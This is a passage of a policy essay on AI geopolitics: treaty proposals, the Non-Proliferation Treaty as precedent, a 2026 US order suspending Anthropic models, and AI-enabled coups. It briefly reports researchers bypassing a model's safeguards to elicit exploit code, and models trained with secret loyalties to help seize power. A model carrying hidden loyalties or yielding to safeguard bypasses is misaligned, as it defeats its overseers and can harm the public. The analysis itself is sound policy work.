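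A state that kept violating the treaty would face sanctions and then attempts to disrupt its project. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher lists destroying infrastructure as a possible penalty. Enforcement could therefore carry the same risk of war as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. But under the treaty, states would have agreed on the rules and would have inspectors to help them judge whether someone had broken them.

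### Does a balance help states reach agreement?

A state that expects to win the race alone has little reason to share control of a technology, as in Aarne and Petrie's model, so the leader is harder to persuade than a state that is behind. According to Astral Codex Ten, China has an extra reason to sign Plan A because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie.

The history of nuclear arms control fits this reasoning fairly well. The Baruch Plan failed while the United States had a nuclear monopoly, and the main treaties limiting nuclear weapons came after the Soviet Union had begun to catch up. But those treaties left each superpower in charge of its own arsenal. They suggest that near-parity can help states agree on limits, but they are not evidence that it leads states to accept common control.

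A balance of power could also make it harder to agree on common control or a halt. In "Anarchy Is What States Make of It" (1992), the political scientist Alexander Wendt argued that states learn to see each other as enemies or friends from how they treat each other. Maintaining a balance involves spying, keeping secrets and preparing for attack, all of which look hostile to the other side. A government that has spent ten years planning to sabotage its rival's data centres will find it hard to trust that rival with a kill switch. Companies and officials who benefit from the competition may also oppose an agreement.

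Supporters of common control reply that rivals can cooperate without first trusting each other. MIRI's Abecassis compares its proposed agreement to military coalitions that former enemies formed against an urgent common threat. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project compares Plan A to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union. Officials from the two countries coordinated constantly while Soviet spies were stealing secrets from the Manhattan Project.

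The wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union suggests that rivals can start to cooperate quickly. But a common enemy held them together, and they were at odds over the Baruch Plan little more than a year after Germany's defeat. An AI agreement would similarly depend on both governments continuing to fear uncontrolled AI more than they fear each other. A balance of power can make signing easier, but it doesn't create that fear.

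Common control can also change the balance of power. Forethought worries that Plan A would let China nearly catch up in chips and algorithms, and that China's industrial strength could then help it win if the deal broke down. It would like versions that keep more of the current American advantage. China would have less reason to accept those, for the same reason that Japan came to resent its smaller share under the naval treaty.

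### Could the authority become the danger?

*Thoughts on AGI and world government* points out that a joint project could gain a decisive strategic advantage if it developed superintelligence first. Its governing board would then, by default, control the most powerful AI in the world, even if the project's constitution was meant to prevent this.

One check is to give rival blocs overlapping powers. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each major bloc keep someone at the factories that make the chips' guarantee processors. The factories' machines could also be locked so that making a different design requires the international body's permission. These checks make secret tampering harder, but they don't stop a majority from openly voting to dominate everyone else.

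It also helps to make the AI easier to stop than to use, as the joint project does with its kill switches and divided model. But this has a cost. If any one of nine governments could shut the project down, and each had a 2% chance of doing so by mistake or for selfish reasons in a given year, the chance of at least one such shutdown would be

$$1-0.98^9 \approx 17\%.$$

An authority that only enforces a halt would be less dangerous if captured, because it would have no superintelligence, but it could still abuse its power to track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues accept this risk because they think the alternative is worse: perhaps one to ten people would control a superintelligence built by a private company. Their argument works well against an unregulated race, but less well against a balance in which several states can resist whoever builds the most powerful AI. Plan A preserves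 more of this ability to resist by leaving each country to regulate its own companies.

### Could an agreement come in time and last?

The nuclear treaty START took nine years of on-and-off negotiation, according to *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. If he is right, a negotiation that slow would end years too late.

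Governments can move faster after a scare. In 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in under two weeks to ban most nuclear tests, although they had discussed a ban for years. That treaty was much easier to verify than any of the AI proposals would be. Scher and colleagues would start with confidence-building measures and add restrictions in stages. This would let governments act before they are ready for a full halt, but a rival could keep racing during the early stages.

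Verification is the other main obstacle. Even Scher says it would be hard to tell harmless uses of AI chips from dangerous ones, and Astral Codex Ten says the monitoring technology for Plan A would take a year or two to prepare. Governments could start on it before they agree on anything else, since they would also need much of it for a balance of power based on limits.

Agreements can also collapse. Astral Codex Ten mentions the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years, and New START, which expired in 2026. The AI Futures Project's researchers think there is only a 5 to 20% chance that something like Plan A will happen. Even if it does, Kokotajlo thinks the chance of total catastrophe would be roughly 15%. He supports the plan because he considers the alternatives worse.

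### How did Washington and Beijing answer calls to slow down?

MIRI notes that in the autumn of 2026, heads of AI companies and more than a thousand employees called for a possible industry slowdown. Neither the US nor the Chinese government agreed to one. Trump and David Sacks cited the competition with China, and China's foreign ministry condemned Amodei's call. The ministry clearly rejected his terms, which included keeping chips from China, but its response doesn't show that Beijing would refuse a slowdown on terms it considered equal.

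Concern about catastrophic risks put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's September meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). But the statements published afterwards set no limits on AI development.

In a memo updated in October, MIRI collects Chinese government statements and concludes that China has shown a willingness to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017. MIRI wants an agreement, so it has reason to read these statements hopefully. China also gives up little by being willing to talk while it is behind. But the memo is still evidence against the claim that approaching Beijing would be pointless.

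Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. This might partly satisfy people in China who want to see safety rules work on American companies first. It might also reduce the American lead less than it seems, because he thinks Chinese progress depends largely on American progress. But in November, Washington was still trying to widen its lead. As in 1946, the leading country wants reliable checks before it gives up any advantage, and its rival has little reason to accept terms that preserve that advantage.

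## Whom does a balance protect, and whom does it shut out?

Most plans for a balance in AI leave the important decisions to the United States and China. A balance between great powers can be disastrous for other countries. Between 1772 and 1795, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland among themselves, partly so that none of them would gain on the others. This preserved the balance between the three powers but left no Polish state.

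A less violent danger is entrenchment, in which present advantages become fixed and those behind cannot catch up or gain a say. It can happen between states, when the leaders keep others from building or using advanced AI. It can happen inside a state, when a government or company uses AI to escape the control of citizens. It can happen over time, when rules that suit today's ranking stay in force after the world has changed. One form can occur without the others. The United States and China could share their models with everybody and still write all the rules, and a country with excellent access to AI could still be a dictatorship.

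### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The closest precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which fixed a ranking of states in a dangerous technology. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. That date had already passed, so only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could ever qualify. China had tested its first bomb little more than two years before the cut-off. India, which first tested in 1974, could join only by giving up nuclear weapons.

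The other members promised never to acquire such weapons and to accept inspections. In return, the treaty affirmed their right to peaceful nuclear energy and required states that could help them with it to do so. It also promised them cheap access to peaceful nuclear explosions, which some engineers hoped to use to dig canals. All members agreed to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament, but the treaty set no deadline. Each of the five nuclear states can block any amendment. Argentina called the treaty "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*.

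Coe and Vaynman (2015) describe the NPT as collusion between the superpowers after the spread of nuclear weapons had disrupted their alliances. The superpowers coerced some states into complying, but this was practical only because most states complied willingly. According to a summary by ISSF, a scholarly forum on international security, the historian Leopoldo Nuti thinks parity and mutual vulnerability pushed the two superpowers into cooperating. If he is right, a balance between the two leading states made them more willing to shut out the rest. The United States and China may likewise find it easier to agree on limits for other countries than on limits for themselves.

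The promise of peaceful energy was kept fairly well. Japan and South Korea, for example, built large nuclear power industries under inspection. Peaceful explosions proved impractical. The record on disarmament is mixed. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to roughly 12,000, but all five recognised nuclear states still have arsenals.

The states without nuclear weapons had the most leverage in 1995, when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required a vote on whether to extend it. They extended it indefinitely in return for several commitments, including one to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. Negotiators finished the test ban the next year, but it has never taken effect, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it.

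Members still meet every five years to review the treaty. The United Nations reports in *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) that this year's conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. The final dispute was mostly about Iran, so the failure alone is weak evidence about disarmament, but the changes to the draft are more informative. Negotiators removed the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely, along with a reference to human control over those weapons. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the five nuclear states worked together to remove specific commitments on disarmament. American and Chinese diplomats criticised each other's arsenals at the same conference, yet they shared an interest in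 keeping their own obligations vague.

### Was the treaty worth having?

The NPT has still greatly benefited the states it ranks lower. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that only North Korea has withdrawn, and that no country has built nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its inspections. More than 30 states have explored getting nuclear weapons, and nine have them today. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s.

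It is hard to say how much of this restraint the treaty caused, because countries that never wanted a bomb had the least reason to refuse to sign. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviews 13 quantitative studies, whose results vary. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the NPT and its enforcement have substantially reduced proliferation. In Brookings' *Experts assess the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, the former American official Robert Einhorn credits inspections, export controls and the threat of sanctions as well as the norm against acquiring a bomb.

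The best argument for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is that it helps neighbours trust one another. A country can more safely do without nuclear weapons if inspectors check that its rivals are doing without them too. Argentina criticised the treaty early on but joined in 1995, after it and Brazil had opened their nuclear programmes to each other's inspectors.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives countries without nuclear weapons much less protection from the nuclear powers. Ukraine joined in 1994 and gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory after Russia, the United States and Britain promised in writing to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later.

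An AI treaty with the same structure would harm outsiders more than a nuclear treaty does. A country can have good hospitals and a modern economy without nuclear weapons, but advanced AI may become important to both.

### Few countries have much computing power

Even without a treaty, most countries are far from being able to build advanced AI. In Segal's figures for large chip clusters, the United States and China together account for 90% of the total. In 2025 researchers at Oxford University counted only 32 countries with data centres specialised for AI, about one country in six. If the other 30 shared the remaining 10% equally, each would have a third of 1%, and the United States would have about 225 times as much as any of them. The two sets of figures measure different things, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

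A country that hosts a data centre also doesn't necessarily control it, since American and Chinese companies operate most of the data centres that other organisations can rent. Segal doubts that middle powers such as India, Japan and the European Union could ever catch up if models keep needing enormous amounts of chips, energy and money, and also begin to improve themselves.

American export controls can affect all of these countries. Nearly every advanced chip depends on American designs, software or machinery, and the United States claims the right to license such chips even when a foreign factory makes them. In January 2025 the Biden administration used this power to issue the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers. It would have let 18 close allies buy freely, limited most other countries to roughly 50,000 advanced chips each over three years, and kept the chips from China.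 AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) notes that the rule put much of eastern Europe in a lower tier than western Europe. The Trump administration dropped the rule just before it was due to apply, but it shows how an effort to hold back one rival can also lead to unequal access among other countries.

### The June 2026 suspension

Restricting access to a model can take effect the same evening, while restricting chips slows a country down over months or years. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its strongest models, which it had released three days before. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including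 Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known case of the US applying export controls to a particular frontier model.

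The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and found that they could do the same. Anthropic was defending its own product, but if its tests were sound, the order denied America's allies a capability they could still get from a Chinese company.

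Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved this on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

The order alarmed politicians in many countries. Nolan (2026) writes in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that it confirmed European fears of an American "kill switch". Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) quotes Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, as saying, "It is never a good idea to have one option". Kerry (2026), a former acting US commerce secretary, argued in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* that the order treated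 allies as adversaries and encouraged them to respond in kind.

AI Frontiers argued that the immediate harm to Europe was small because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities and open models were only months behind. It also suggested that Washington may have wanted to stop everyone, including Americans, from using Fable 5, and used export controls because they were available. The episode is therefore weak evidence that the United States plans to shut foreigners out, though much stronger evidence that it could. Foreign governments had no say in the decision, and they would have had far fewer alternatives if the order had covered every American company.

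Losing access could do the most harm in cybersecurity. The European Union had already waited about two months longer than a group of American organisations for access to Anthropic's Mythos model, which finds security flaws.

### What can countries on the outside do?

China presents itself as the alternative to an American monopoly. Its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and China founded it in July 2026, according to the Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua. At a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies, Xi Jinping proposed an international community for developing open AI models. *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, argues that American restrictions push China towards self-reliance, which Washington then takes as a reason for more restrictions.

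Such an organisation could give poorer countries a voice that they don't have in Washington. But China also benefits when other countries adopt its models, and its history with the NPT is a reason for caution, because it may object to exclusive groups mainly when it isn't a member. China denounced the treaty for years as a superpower plot, joined in 1992 as one of the five recognised nuclear states, and in 2026 worked with the other four to weaken their commitments.

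Open-weight models protect a country against a sudden cut-off, because nobody can switch off a copy that its hospitals and ministries run on their own machines. They protect it less well against falling behind, because the copy doesn't improve unless someone trains it further, the developer may not publish the next version, and running a model for a whole economy takes a lot of chips. Criminals can also get copies, and the developer can't take them back.

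Middle powers could try to build their own advanced AI. Kerry counts about 46 governments paying for some 135 "sovereign AI" projects. So many separate projects seem unlikely to compete with the leading companies. AI Frontiers notes that Meta is investing 125 billion dollars this year, more than Germany's defence budget, and still trails OpenAI and Anthropic. AI Frontiers suggests that several governments could pool their purchases, as European countries did to build the Eurofighter.

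The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also control parts of the chip supply chain that American AI companies need. This gives them leverage, but cutting off new chips would take months to have much effect, whereas Washington's order to Anthropic worked within hours. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also depend on American military protection, so they would struggle to make such a threat believable.

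A say in decisions about frontier models may be more realistic. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* calls for a transatlantic forum to settle disputes over these models. The United States already has its own coalition, Pax Silica, in which 24 governments have agreed to cooperate on AI supply chains. A country that depends on American models would gain more from a promise of several months' notice before its access is cut off than from another declaration of partnership.

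### Would more holders make a two-power balance steadier?

Political scientists have had a similar argument about nuclear weapons. In 1981 Waltz suggested that their gradual spread might make the world safer, because even a weak state with a few bombs can deter an attack. Scott Sagan replied that armed forces make mistakes, and that some new nuclear states might have weak civilian control or arsenals that are easy to attack. No country that acquired the bomb after 1945 has used it in war, which fits Waltz's view, though luck could explain a good part of that record.

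With AI, Sagan's side of the argument looks stronger. A nuclear weapon can sit in storage for decades, while states will use advanced AI every day and could lose control of it without intending to attack anyone. Each new holder also has to manage its relations with every existing one. Among $n$ holders there are

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs, so two holders form one pair, three form three and nine form 36. Not every pair will be hostile, but each one is a relationship in which a government could misread a warning or blame the wrong country for a cyberattack.

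Rivalry between the leading states can also make it harder to control who gets the technology. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* argues that fewer countries can get what they need to build a nuclear bomb when suppliers form a cartel, and that great-power competition makes such a cartel harder to maintain. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that a three-way nuclear arms race would weaken the barriers to proliferation. If the United States and China compete for AI customers, a country that one refuses to supply can turn to the other.

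A third bloc would steady the balance most if it could join the weaker side and stop the stronger one. It doesn't have enough computing power to do this yet, because the United States has more than all other countries combined.

Britain could still help to check agreements. It already has much of the world's capacity for testing AI, according to AI Frontiers, and a state that isn't trying to win the race may find it easier to get the United States and China to accept its inspectors. But Britain is a close American ally, so China would probably want inspectors from elsewhere as well. Increasing the number of countries that can use, test and inspect advanced AI seems safer than increasing the number that train the most dangerous systems.

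### Balanced abroad, unchecked at home

A balance of power may keep foreign armies out, but it doesn't stop a country's own leaders, or the people who run its AI companies, from seizing power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, points out that taking over a country has always required the cooperation of many people. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the government running, and any of them might refuse. If AI can do their jobs, plotters need far fewer people.

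Suppose a coup needs 500 people and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The plotters then have only a

$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.7\%$$

chance of keeping it secret. If AI replaces all but ten of these people, the chance rises to about 90%. People in a real conspiracy influence one another, so the true figures would differ, but needing fewer accomplices would still make a coup much easier to hide.

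Davidson and his co-authors describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. Somebody at an AI company could train a secret loyalty into a model, and that loyalty would persist after the army started using the model. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a coup, break into military networks or design weapons.

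International rivalry can make this easier. It gives governments a reason to automate their armed forces quickly and to put their best AI into secret projects that few people can inspect. After a coup, a nuclear deterrent would protect the new rulers as well as it protected the old ones, since no other country is likely to risk nuclear war to undo the coup. The Soviet Union remained a police state throughout the decades when it balanced the power of the United States.

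However, a balance limits how far the damage spreads. Suppose every state with advanced AI has a 5% chance of a coup. If one state dominates the world, plotters have a 5% chance of ruling everyone. With two evenly matched states, the chance of at least one coup rises to 9.75%, but the chance of a coup in both is only 0.25%. This again assumes that the coups are independent, though a coup in one country could frighten the other into giving its own leaders emergency powers. While one of the two remains free, it can shelter exiles and resist the other.

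Davidson and his co-authors recommend training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, having auditors look for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the strongest systems. Some safety measures could work against this shared access. The Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, a French advisory council, reports in *Fable 5 & Mythos 5* that an American executive order of June 2026 calls on companies to give the government 30 days of early access to new models. Anthropic has since promised officials expanded early access.

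Testing before release is sensible, but it means that only one company and the executive branch have access to a powerful model for a month. That may not matter much now, but it would during an intelligence explosion. A government could reduce the danger by giving access at the same time to testers who answer to the legislature.

### What keeps a balance from becoming entrenchment?

A balance is less likely to entrench the leading states if other states can join them, share the benefits, and influence and later revise the rules, and if citizens can still check their own governments. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did well on some of these conditions and badly on others.

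| Condition | The nuclear case | A possible version for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Path to entry | None after the cut-off date | Any state can qualify by meeting security and safety standards |
| Shared benefits | Help with nuclear energy, under inspection | Access to models, with notice before any cut-off |
| Voice in the rules | Every member takes part, but each of the five can block amendments | Outsiders have votes on access and inspection |
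| Review dates | A conference every five years, and one decisive vote after 25 years | Regular votes that change what the leaders may do |
| Domestic checks | None | Independent audits of AI in the armed forces and government |

Excluding new states was easier to justify for nuclear weapons than it would be for AI, because admitting more states would have meant more nuclear arsenals. The exclusion was also imperfect, since in 2008 the main nuclear suppliers exempted India from their usual restrictions on civil trade, although it had built its bomb outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. For AI, a cut-off date for admission would encourage states to rush ahead to meet it. Basing admission on standards of conduct would reward states for making their systems safer, provided that the leading states couldn't keep raising the standards to exclude newcomers.

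Sharing the benefits was also simpler with nuclear energy. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to about 5%, while weapons usually need about 90%, and inspectors can measure the difference. But an AI model that can repair a hospital's software may also be able to attack it. AI benefits will therefore have to come with safeguards, which give the supplier some power over the user. To limit that power, an agreement could let a country keep using the models it already has during a dispute and let the supplier cut off access only for a specific, serious misuse.

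A vote gives a state little influence if it can't affect what the leading states care about. Great powers won't join an agreement that lets a majority of small states dictate their defence policy, but they could keep a veto over new limits on themselves without having one over other countries' access to AI. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the nuclear states have kept a veto over every amendment, and the other members have had to rely on persuasion.

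Review dates help outsiders only if the leaders lose something when talks fail. In 1995 the nuclear states faced the risk that the NPT would be extended only for another fixed period. Once its members had extended it indefinitely, later conferences could fail without affecting the nuclear states' rights. But if an AI agreement simply expired, the country with the most chips would gain the most from the end of all limits. A better agreement would keep the limits and the shared access in place after a missed deadline and stop the leaders from training anything more powerful.

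Domestic checks will be the hardest to put in a treaty. The NPT does not regulate how governments treat their citizens, and the Chinese Communist Party would be very unlikely to accept foreign limits on its own power. Both governments might accept a narrower rule against hidden loyalties in military AI, since neither wants a small group to take over the other's nuclear weapons. That rule would not protect people whose rulers openly use AI against them.
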